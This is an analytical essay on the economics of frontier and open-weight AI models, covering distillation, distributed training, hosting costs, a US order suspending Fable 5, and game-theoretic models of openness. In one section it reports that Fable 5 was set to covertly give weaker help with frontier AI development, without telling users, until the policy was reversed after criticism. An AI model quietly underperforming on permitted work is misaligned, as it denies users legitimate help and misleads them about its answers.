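Labs now also use their own models to do research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's R&D had accelerated over the past year and that AI itself caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips as well. The argument uses a model in which

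software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI quadruples the effective labour while compute stays the same, progress is about 2.1 times as fast, and if compute also quadruples, it is four times as fast. The gains go mostly to labs that have both a very strong model and plenty of chips to test the ideas it generates. It is unclear how far this has gone, but in one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used only about 12% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

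### Arriving second

Matching an existing level of AI capability takes far fewer resources than reaching it first. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Improvements like these have greatly reduced the computing needed for a given capability. Barnett estimates that developers limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips could still have produced about half of the 36. But among improvements that took significant resources to develop, the computing required doubled every year.

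The savings reach outsiders quickly. In August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were matching frontier performance within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the best open-weight models of early 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones. A growing number of developers can reach any given level of performance, but the frontier has advanced by the time they do.

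A follower can also skip many of the experiments, because it can read what the leaders publish, hear rumours and study their products. If so, followers should use a larger share of their R&D computing for final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share of 22.6% compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai barely does. MiniMax's share might be as low as 12% if its Hailuo video models are excluded, so Denain and Wu treat the evidence as inconclusive.

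Distillation is the most disputed shortcut. A trailing developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. These can include worked proofs, computer programs and long records of an agent using tools, all of which would cost a lot to commission from people.

Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs, but distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers commonly use it. Chinese officials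 reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July 2026. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Outsiders have trouble telling from a model's behaviour whether it was distilled from another lab's model. For instance, Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it may have learned that from AI-written text on the web.

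If each of the 13 million exchanges held 2,000 tokens, MiniMax collected 26 billion tokens, or less than 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set. So distillation of this kind can't replace pretraining, and a company needs a strong base model before the answers are much use. But good answers to hard questions can replace costly post-training data and some of the experiments, which make up most of R&D spending, so the effect could be far larger than one would expect from the 0.2% figure. It seems safer to treat distillation as one factor among several.

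Distillation also works only on models that the follower can query, so the follower cannot copy a lab's strongest model if the lab keeps it for internal use.

### One training run, many buildings

In ordinary training, many chips work together on one shared set of weights. At each step, every group of chips computes its own correction to the weights, and the groups must exchange and average these corrections before continuing. This requires extremely fast connections, so developers prefer to put all the chips in one place.

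In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that needs far less traffic between sites. Each site receives a full copy of the weights and trains it alone for H steps on its own share of the data. The sites then exchange the total change each has made since the last exchange. The software averages these changes, uses the average to update the shared weights and sends every site the result. This cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of H compared with exchanging after every step.

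Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters, each correction takes 4 bytes and a step takes ten seconds.

- If the sites exchange corrections at every step, each one sends 40 gigabytes every 10 seconds, which takes a connection of 32 gigabits a second.
- If they exchange every 100 steps and round each number to a single byte, each one sends 10 gigabytes every 1,000 seconds, which takes 80 megabits a second.

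That is 400 times less, and many office connections could carry it. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used the same interval and rounding to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents.

With this method, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned, especially when the intervals are long or there are many sites. Each site must also hold the whole model and the extra numbers needed for training, so for a very large model each site would have to be a small data centre.

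Training runs that anyone with suitable machines can join over the internet are still far smaller than frontier runs. In March 2026, Covenant-72B's developers called it the largest such pretraining run so far. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), that took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, somewhat more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 2,000 times higher. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate a 2,000-fold increase takes roughly five years.

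The large labs can also use these methods. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Epoch AI suggests that developers may spread training over more clusters as they reach limits on how long a run can last. This makes it easier to find enough power, but the lab owns or rents every site, so it does not enable new developers to train frontier models.

Reinforcement learning is easier to split up because most of the work is generating attempts, which machines can do separately. Cursor and Fireworks divided the work this way for Composer 2. If post-training keeps growing as a share of training, outside machines could do more of the work, though someone would still have to pretrain the base model.

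### Does pretraining still confer a lasting advantage?

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that large pretraining budgets do not give labs an advantage. Most pretraining text comes from the public internet, so it gives nobody an edge. DeepSeek reportedly trained its reasoning model R1 for under $6 million. OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because heavier post-training on a smaller base gave better results. Grogan thinks the huge budgets mainly served to push up valuations, as cloud companies invested in the labs and the labs spent the money on those companies' computers.

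The DeepSeek figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only the chip time for a final training run. According to DeepSeek's own report on the base model, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which took most of the R&D computing at the three companies in the table. OpenAI has also gone back to larger runs, and GPT-6 Astra now has the highest estimate of any model.

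Grogan's argument about circular money is stronger. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its main investors. But customers now pay for much of the computing. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its combined compute and staff costs, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at a positive $3.9 billion.

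The labs' behaviour also suggests that they think larger base models are worth the money. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Cursor chose to train a bigger base model even though it knew how far post-training could take one built by another developer. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company may overspend for fear of falling behind, and much of the money goes to experiments and post-training.

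Grogan is probably right that no single pretrained model keeps its lead for long. Only a few companies can stay at the frontier, because a lead that fades within months has to be renewed with another expensive model, and few can keep paying for new ones. During those months, each company can charge for something nobody else offers, and it would lose much of that opportunity if it published the weights on the day of release.

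## What would full release of the weights change?

If a leading lab published the weights of its best model, its customers could keep paying the lab for each token, rent the model from another host, or run it themselves. Many of the benefits of open weights depend on which option they choose.

| | Closed model, hosted access | Open-weight model on a rented host | Open-weight model on the firm's own machines |
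|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning** | Only the methods the developer offers | Whatever the host supports | Anything the firm has the chips and staff for |
| **Inspecting internals** | The model's output only | Usually the same, but the firm can study a downloaded copy | Every weight and every intermediate number |
| **Privacy** | The developer, or a cloud it licenses, handles the data | The host handles the data | The data can stay in the building |
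| **Choice of host** | The developer and the clouds it licenses | Any host that meets the licence terms | The firm needs no host |
| **Price** | The developer sets it | Hosts can compete | Hardware, electricity and staff |
| **Version stability** | The developer can change or retire a version | The host can too, but the firm can move | Nothing changes until the firm changes it |
| **Withdrawal** | The developer or a government can end access | One host can end access, and the firm can move | The firm keeps its copy |

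### Retraining a model and looking inside it

Hardware is the main limit on fine-tuning for a firm that holds the weights. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives practical minimums for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. One Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can run the model at 16 bits per parameter or train a LoRA adapter for it. Full fine-tuning takes eight chips. Eight chips are usually too few for reinforcement learning that updates every weight, the method Cursor used for Composer 2. If memory needs grow in proportion to a model's size, full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 would take around 750 of these chips. Most firms would be allowed to retrain all of a frontier model's weights but could only afford to train adapters.

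Anyone who holds the weights can also study how a model reaches its answers. Suppose the housing association suspects that its model writes harsher replies to tenants who mention welfare benefits. With hosted access, it can send pairs of letters that differ only in that detail and compare the drafts. With the weights, a researcher can also record the numbers that each layer produces for a thousand letters and look for a pattern that appears only when a letter mentions benefits. If removing that pattern makes the drafts kinder, that is good evidence that the pattern caused the harshness.

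Studying the weights takes expertise, and a pattern that a researcher finds in them may have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. Without the training data, researchers also can't tell where the pattern came from. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists auditability among the reasons firms adopt open models, but the weights alone allow only a partial audit.

### Where the letters go, and what they cost

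Tenants' letters mention debts, illnesses and family disputes. Alderson points out in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that some organisations find it difficult or impossible to send very sensitive data to a lab's data centre, and that they can avoid doing so by running a model on their own premises. A closed developer can also change its data terms from one model to the next. For Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy hurt it with customers. A firm that had promised its clients that no supplier would store their data could not have used the model. Renting an open-weight model from a host still means trusting someone with the data, but the firm can look for a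 host with better terms or one in its own country.

Once a model's weights are released, customers can usually choose among several companies that host it. Meta says Muse Spark Open was available through seven platforms on its release day. One of them, OpenRouter, can switch a customer's requests to another host when the current one fails or a cheaper one appears.

Alderson says hosted open-weight models generally cost less than 10% as much per token as frontier models. The discount is much smaller for the strongest open models. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best one scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index of ability and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. Competition between hosts doesn't always lower prices, since most of Kimi K3's first hosts charged the same as Moonshot. In August, DeepSeek raised its output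 price by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model.

Being able to switch may benefit even customers who never do. Alderson compares open-weight models to generic drugs, which hold down the price of older medicines while the big companies charge more for new ones. By that analogy, full release would be like selling a generic version of the newest drug on the day it launches, though the lab could still charge extra for reliability, support and a contract with a large company.

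### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order followed a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

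Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Americans'. Its other models kept running. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after nearly nineteen days. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed the change. Lutnick's letter listed the terms Anthropic had agreed to, according to 9to5Mac: looking for security risks in its models, working with the government on protocols for future releases, and reporting malicious activity.

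Few firms can have built much on a three-day-old model, and those that had could fall back on Anthropic's older ones. The same order against a model that a firm had relied on for a year would have done far more damage. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A supplier can also withdraw a model for commercial reasons. OpenAI, for example, announced that it would stop supplying Cursor.

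If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, a firm in Berlin that had downloaded them could have kept working through all nineteen days. A firm that rented the model from an American host might have lost access, because the government could have sent that host a similar order. American firms with their own copies might have had to deny foreign colleagues access to them. Open weights therefore best protect firms that have their own machines outside the reach of the government issuing the order. For the same reason, nobody can recall a released model that turns out to be dangerous.

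When the service came back in July, Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A firm whose software had worked in early June could have met new refusals in July without changing anything. A downloaded model stays the same, so a firm can test it once and rely on the result, but it doesn't improve either. If the housing law changes, the association has to supply the new rules itself or fine-tune the model on them.

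### Worse answers without a warning

Two days before the export controls, Anthropic had already apologised for covertly limiting Fable 5's help with frontier AI development. The model's system card, a 319-page safety document, said that Fable 5 would respond less effectively to requests in this area, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users would not be told when this happened. By contrast, Fable 5 openly passed requests that touched on cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

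Critics included people who usually side with Anthropic. Lambert called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic reversed it within about a day. Users would now see when a flagged request was sent to Opus 4.8, and programmers using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

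Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the limits. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, which meant a quicker launch and fewer mistaken refusals. But a programmer can't distinguish a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary error, and may spend days looking for the fault in the wrong place. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make it.

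Once a firm has downloaded a model, the developer can't add a restriction like this to the firm's copy. The developer could still have trained the weakness in before release, and nobody could find it just by reading the weights. But people with identical copies can test them for as long as they like, compare results and train the weakness away. A rented host can also make answers worse, for instance by compressing the model too heavily to save money. The firm can check for this by comparing the host's answers with those from the original weights.

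### What it takes to run the file

Publishing a model doesn't make it any smaller. At 4 bits per parameter, which is half a byte, the memory needed for the weights alone is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × 4 ÷ 8

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | A person with a good graphics card |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 GB | A small firm with one or two top-end desktop computers |
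| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB (1.4 TB) | A cloud host, or a large organisation with its own servers |

The computer also needs working memory. The software stores some numbers for every token in the conversation so far to avoid repeating work, so memory use grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer* lists 18 gigabytes as enough to run the 30-billion-parameter model, while Notebookcheck recommends a graphics card with 24 gigabytes.

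At 4 bits per parameter, Muse Spark Open's weights would fit on one of the 512-gigabyte Apple computers that Meta used, with about 100 gigabytes to spare. Two could hold the model at 8 bits per parameter, which takes 816 gigabytes. Speed is also limited, because the computer has to read the 42 billion active parameters for each token. At 4 bits, that is 21 gigabytes, and the computer can read 1,200 gigabytes a second, so a single conversation can run at about 57 tokens a second at most. This is faster than a housing officer can read, but far too slow for a company serving thousands of customers at once.

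Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file is larger than the table suggests because Moonshot stores some of the weights at higher precision. A user's guide on Moonshot AI's download page gives the minimum hardware as eight Nvidia B300 chips, which have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, or sixteen of the smaller B200. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving the model. If a B300 rented for $5 an hour, eight would cost about $29,000 a month however little they were used, so the housing association would do better to pay a host by the token.

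A firm that insists on using its own hardware therefore has to choose between a large bill and a weaker model. On the index Mozilla used, the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below. If a lab released a frontier model of Kimi K3's size or larger, the change for most firms would be a wider choice of hosts.

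### Why open models reach production less often

Many developers who use open models do not run them in a live product. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Only 51% of those using open models ran them in a live product, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

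The gap is smaller across all the developers surveyed. Multiplying the percentages gives about 40% with an open model in production and about 45% with a closed one. Anyone can download an open model for free, so more people probably try one out of curiosity, which would lower the share who go on to use it seriously.

Model quality does not seem to be the main obstacle to using open models. Only 17% of the 1,411 respondents in Mozilla's table of challenges said that performance was not good enough. More named the cost of infrastructure or computing (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance and updates (24%), and the difficulty of deployment, hosting or scaling (23%). In Mozilla's comparison of 1,410 developers, those who had given up open models cited cost and compliance about as often as those still using them, but were more likely to cite operational problems.

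Privacy's high place on the list is a little surprising, since Mozilla also reports that cost and privacy are developers' top reasons for choosing models. Both answers make sense if developers who keep data in-house must also secure it themselves, which a closed provider would otherwise do for them.

Larger companies were no better than small ones at getting open models into production. Among 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models stayed between 53% and 57%. Because large enterprises have more money and expertise, SlashData concludes that the barrier is instead a lack of good tools for hosting, upgrading and managing open models. That is plausible, but large companies also tend to prefer suppliers that guarantee service and confidentiality by contract, and the survey can't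 separate the two explanations. Either way, a stronger open model would not by itself remove the obstacles that developers mention most.

### Using a frontier model and building the next one

People who hold a model's weights can sometimes improve it. Cursor made Kimi K2.5 much better at one kind of work, so Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* goes slightly too far in arguing that they can use a model "but not improve upon it". But Cursor also decided that it needed a much larger base model, which the old weights could not supply.

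Releasing the weights would not give a rival the training data, the code that kept thousands of chips working together, the record of failed experiments or the chips for the next run. A rival would need much of this to build a better model. The rival could still start from the released model, study its design and use it to generate as much training text as it liked, without a provider closing its account. That would bring it close to the released model very quickly, but by then the lab that published the model would be training a successor.

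This argument is weaker if the released model can do some of the research. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can improve a small language model through post-training. In results that Moonshot AI published in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 36.6, compared with 41.4 for Fable 5 and 34.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On MLS-Bench-Lite, another test of machine-learning research, the three models scored 48.3, 49.9 and 46.2 respectively. Anyone who can afford to run Kimi K3 can have an AI research assistant nearly as good as the closed ones on sale that summer. Anthropic can restrict the help that Fable 5 gives with frontier AI development, but Moonshot cannot do this with downloaded copies of K3.

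Tadepalli's formula for software progress, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Take a follower with 1% of a leading lab's research labour and 1% of its R&D computing. Its software improves at 1% of the leader's rate. Now suppose that a released model gives the follower as much effective labour as the leader has. Its rate rises to

0.01^0.45 ≈ 0.13

or about an eighth of the leader's. That would be an enormous improvement for the follower, but on its own it would still leave the follower further behind each year.

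Even an eighth is probably too high. AI researchers run on chips, so a follower with 1% of the computing could run far fewer copies of the model than the leader and would have fewer chips left to test their ideas. The leader may also be using a stronger model that it hasn't released. But the formula assumes that computing will stay as important to research as it is now. If AI systems found a way to train frontier models with a thousandth of the computing, small groups with a released model could compete with the leading labs. Astral Codex Ten recalls a similar worry from 2016, when critics of OpenAI's original plan to be open assumed that progress would come from algorithms that anyone could copy. So far, the cost of computing has prevented this.

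## When does a developer gain by releasing its weights?

The high cost of training keeps imitators out, but the developer also has to recover it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to serve. If the developer charges $4 per million tokens, it makes $2 per million after serving costs, so it has to sell 500 trillion tokens to recover the cost of training.

Suppose the developer publishes the weights on launch day under a permissive licence. A rival host has no training costs to recover, so it can profitably charge $3, and another host can then undercut it at $2.50. If competition brings the price down to $2, the developer can match it and keep every customer, but its margin is zero, so it loses the whole $1 billion however many tokens it sells.

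*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) makes the same point about R1, which DeepSeek published in January 2025. Once anyone could host R1, the cost of renting chips limited its price. But prices don't always fall that far. Most of Kimi K3's first hosts matched Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Few companies had enough chips for a model of that size, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions when demand exceeded its capacity. If the price in the example fell only to $3 and the developer kept half the customers, it would earn $250 million and lose $750 million.

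The cost of a release also depends on its timing, because once a developer has trained a model, releasing it costs only the profit the developer would otherwise have made. Suppose a rival publishes an equally good open model four months after launch, which is about the recent average lag, and the price falls to $2 anyway. If the developer has sold 40% of its tokens by then, it has earned $400 million and will earn nothing more, so releasing the weights at that point costs it nothing. A follower whose model is no better than existing open ones gives up very little profit even if it releases the weights on launch day. But a developer that expected to earn only $400 million would not have spent $1 billion on training, so a release that costs nothing after training can still discourage developers from training the next model if everyone expects it.

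### Giving away the model to sell something else

A developer can afford to give a model away if doing so sells enough of another product. In the example, the $2 that it costs to serve a million tokens is income for whoever supplies the computers. Suppose a chipmaker earns $0.50 of profit from each $2. To recover $1 billion, its free model has to generate 2,000 trillion tokens of extra use on its chips, four times as much as the original developer sold. If the model cost $30 million, 60 trillion tokens would be enough. A similar calculation applies to cloud companies, except that some of the extra use goes to rival clouds. But other hosts can't take advertisers from a company such as Meta by running its model.

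Taboga looks for signs of this in share prices between 15 and 17 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, fell 35.1%, and MiniMax fell 17.1%. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, such as cloud computing and phones. Alibaba lost 0.7% and Tencent 1.3%, while Xiaomi gained 3.9%. Taboga concludes that open weights shift the industry's profits to firms with distribution, infrastructure and established customers, rather than destroying those profits.

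These figures are weak evidence about the effect of releasing weights. Companies were reporting earnings that week, investors were revaluing chip shares and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again, so Taboga doesn't treat the price changes as effects of K3. A strong closed model from Moonshot might have hurt Zhipu just as badly. A conglomerate's shares would also move less than a specialist's because AI is a smaller part of its business. Investors' first reactions can also be wrong. Nvidia's shares fell 17% after R1 came out, on fears that cheaper AI would need fewer chips, but demand for AI chips did not fall over the next eighteen months.

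### Collecting from the hosts

The developer can also host its own model and hope that customers prefer to buy from the model's maker. Licences with revenue thresholds, like Kimi K3's, add income from the other hosts. If every host in the example pays the developer $2 per million tokens, each host's costs rise to $4 and the price can't stay below that. The developer gets its $1 billion back while other companies supply the chips.

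The main weakness of the fee is that small hosts are exempt. At $2 per million tokens, a host can sell 10 trillion tokens a year before it passes K3's $20 million revenue threshold, so fifty small hosts could serve all 500 trillion tokens without paying Moonshot anything. Few large customers would want to depend on hosts that small, but a company with its own servers can avoid the fee by running K3 internally. The developer therefore has to keep its fee low enough that customers don't bother to avoid it. Outlook Business reported that Moonshot was seeking revenue-sharing deals with large American technology companies, but it is unclear how much these would bring in.

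Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, study how a developer and a downstream firm might divide revenue. The two first agree on the developer's share, δ. The developer then brings the model to performance α₀, and the downstream firm improves it to α₁. Revenue equals α₁. With costs that rise with the square of each side's improvement, the profits are

developer: δα₁ − c₀α₀²

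downstream firm: (1 − δ)α₁ − c₁(α₁ − α₀)²

A developer that could dictate the terms would still give up a third of the revenue if improving the product cost it twice as much as it cost the downstream firm (c₀ = 2 and c₁ = 1). If the developer takes all the revenue, the downstream firm does no work and the developer makes 0.125. If it takes two-thirds, the downstream firm has a reason to improve the product, and the developer makes 0.167.

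Laufer and colleagues find that when there are many downstream firms, each becomes a contributor that improves the model, a free-rider that sells it unimproved, or an abstainer that doesn't use it. A firm's role depends on whether its share of revenue covers its fixed costs and whether a little more work on the model would earn the firm more than it costs.

In this game neither side earns anything without an agreement, so both have a reason to make one. This assumption fits hosted access fairly well. But if a developer releases its weights under an MIT licence, the downstream firm can use the model without an agreement, and the developer has little left to bargain with. A revenue-threshold licence lets the developer keep some bargaining power over large hosts, provided it can enforce the terms.

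Monetising an open-source model may also bring additional legal duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties but denies the exemption to products that the developer monetises.

### Researchers, governments and the competition

Releasing weights could also lower a developer's staff costs, since researchers may prefer to work where outsiders can use and build on what they make. If openness let a lab with Anthropic's recent staff costs hire equally good people for 5% less, which is a guess, it would save about $340 million a year. That is substantial, but it would cover only a third of the training cost in the example.

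Governments can pay part of a developer's costs. Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, doesn't have to earn back its cost from customers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes city subsidies that cover up to 30% of a firm's computing costs in Beijing and up to 50% in Shenzhen. These subsidies pay for computing rather than openness, so they make release more affordable without directly rewarding it.

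A follower may also release a model to hurt a leader. Suppose the follower could earn $50 million by selling its model, while the leader expects $1 billion from a similar one. By publishing its weights, the follower gives up at most $50 million but could wipe out much of the leader's profit, leaving the leader less money for its next model. However, every other follower would benefit equally without giving up anything. The release may also hurt the leader less than it hurts the follower's other rivals. In the days around the K3 announcement, contracts that track the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5.0% and 1.8%, far less than the shares of Moonshot's Chinese rivals, though these contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may be a poor guide to the damage.

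Qiu and colleagues put the less tangible rewards into a formula. Openness, ω, runs from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public). Leaving out any regulatory penalty, the developer's profit is

[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − hα₁(1 − ω)

where ε is the reputational reward per unit of performance, δ the share of revenue from a closed model, and h the cost of hosting. As the developer opens the model, it swaps revenue for reputation and passes hosting costs on to users. The main result is that developers tend to close their models as base performance rises, because a strong model sells well without help from downstream firms.

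Part of this result comes from the term α₀ω, the cost of documenting the model and managing its safety risks. For a fully open model, this cost equals everything the unimproved model could have earned, which seems very high for documentation and safety work. With α₀ = 1, ε = 0.15 and h = 0.01, a fully open developer loses about 0.78, while a closed one with half the revenue makes 0.49. But even without this cost, a strong enough model is still worth keeping closed if δ stays fixed and δ − h is greater than ε. That conclusion also fits the lag between the best closed and open models.

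### Harvest, Defend or Dominate

These calculations treat price and release separately, but a developer can also cut its price to keep customers who could leave more easily if the weights were open. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; latest version November 2026) analyses both choices in a two-period game.

The players are an established developer, a downstream firm, the firm's users and a rival developer that enters in period 2. In period 1, the established developer chooses a high or low fee per unit of use, w₁, and a level of openness, η₁, between 0 and a maximum. Openness means anything that makes a model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and licence terms, so hosted access can also be fairly open. The downstream firm then decides how much work, Q₁, to put into adapting the model. Users respond to quality, so their use of the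 product also equals Q₁. In period 2, the rival offers its own model at the low fee, and the downstream firm chooses between the two developers' models and adapts its product again.

The downstream firm receives θ for each unit of use and keeps θ − w after paying the fee. Its costs of adaptation are:

- In period 1: cQ₁² ÷ (1 + η₁)
- In period 2, if it stays: cQ₂² ÷ [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]
- In period 2, if it switches: cQ₂² ÷ [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂′)]

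Here η₂ and η₂′ are the openness of the established developer's model and the rival's in period 2. The number k measures how much experience with one family of models lowers the cost of adapting it again. Suppose a software company builds a letter-writing product for housing associations. It learns that the model confuses clause numbers in long leases and works out how to prevent this. That knowledge helps if the company stays with the same family, and in the basic game it is useless with any other. But fine-tuning scripts that the developer published in period 1 may also work with the rival's model, which is why η₁ lowers the cost of switching.

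Nobody has a third period to worry about, so both developers choose maximum openness in period 2. Over the range of k that Xu and colleagues study, the established developer also has to match the low fee to have any chance of keeping the customer. The downstream firm then stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

meaning that its experience is worth at least as much as the published material. In period 1 it chooses Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) ÷ 2c, so both a lower fee and more openness lead it to do more work and gain more experience. But more openness also makes it easier to leave.

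This gives the developer three strategies. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee with full openness, earning as much as it can in period 1 and accepting the loss of the customer. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but limits openness just enough to keep the customer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee so that the customer gains a lot of experience, which lets the developer be more open without losing the customer.

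| Value of experience (k) | Best strategy | Fee in period 1 | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Adaptation work in period 1 | Supplier in period 2 | Developer's income over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Rival | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Established developer | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Established developer | 9.5 |

*Calculated from the formulas of Xu and colleagues, with their illustrative values θ = 5 and c = 1, and fees of 2.5 or 0.5.*

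Openness falls sharply and then rises as experience becomes more valuable. With the values in the table, the developer switches from Harvest to Defend at k = 0.192 and from Defend to Dominate at k = 0.237. A developer that publishes almost everything may therefore have given up on keeping its customers or may be confident that they'll stay, and its fee helps indicate which.

The game leaves out self-hosting and rival hosts, so the downstream firm pays the developer's fee even when the model is fully open. If full openness meant releasing the weights under an MIT licence, other hosts could undercut the high fee, and Harvest would earn far less than 7.8. The game is therefore more useful for studying how much documentation, tooling and freedom to adapt a developer offers alongside its own paid service. Alibaba, for example, publishes Qwen models and also charges customers to run them on its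 cloud.

### When compulsory openness backfires

Suppose a government requires every developer to choose maximum openness. A developer that was already using Harvest changes nothing. One that was using Defend becomes more open at the same fee, and society gains. But one that was using Dominate can no longer keep its customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee in period 1. It switches to Harvest and raises the fee.

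With k = 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and the downstream firm cuts its adaptation work in period 1 from 5.4 to 3.1. Welfare, which Xu and colleagues define as all profits plus the benefit to users, falls from 29.6 to 16.6 in that period. In period 2 it rises from 129.1 to 137.5 because the newly published material makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt. Total welfare over the two periods falls by about 3%, an outcome Xu and colleagues call an openness trap.

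With these values, the trap occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the range studied. It disappears if even a little experience carries over to the rival's model. A second parameter represents this carry-over, and it works like k but lowers the cost of switching. Once it exceeds about 0.005, or 2% of k, the rule no longer lowers welfare anywhere in the range. The trap also disappears if published material improves the efficiency of adapting the rival's model at most two-thirds as much as it does for the developer's own.

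If the rival has to pay a small sum to enter the market, the trap becomes somewhat more likely, because the rule leads the rival to enter and incur that cost. At intermediate entry costs, however, a developer that is free to choose may publish so little that the rival stays out, then charge the high fee in period 2 as well. In the authors' example, a rule that lets the rival in then raises welfare, even after subtracting the cost of entry.

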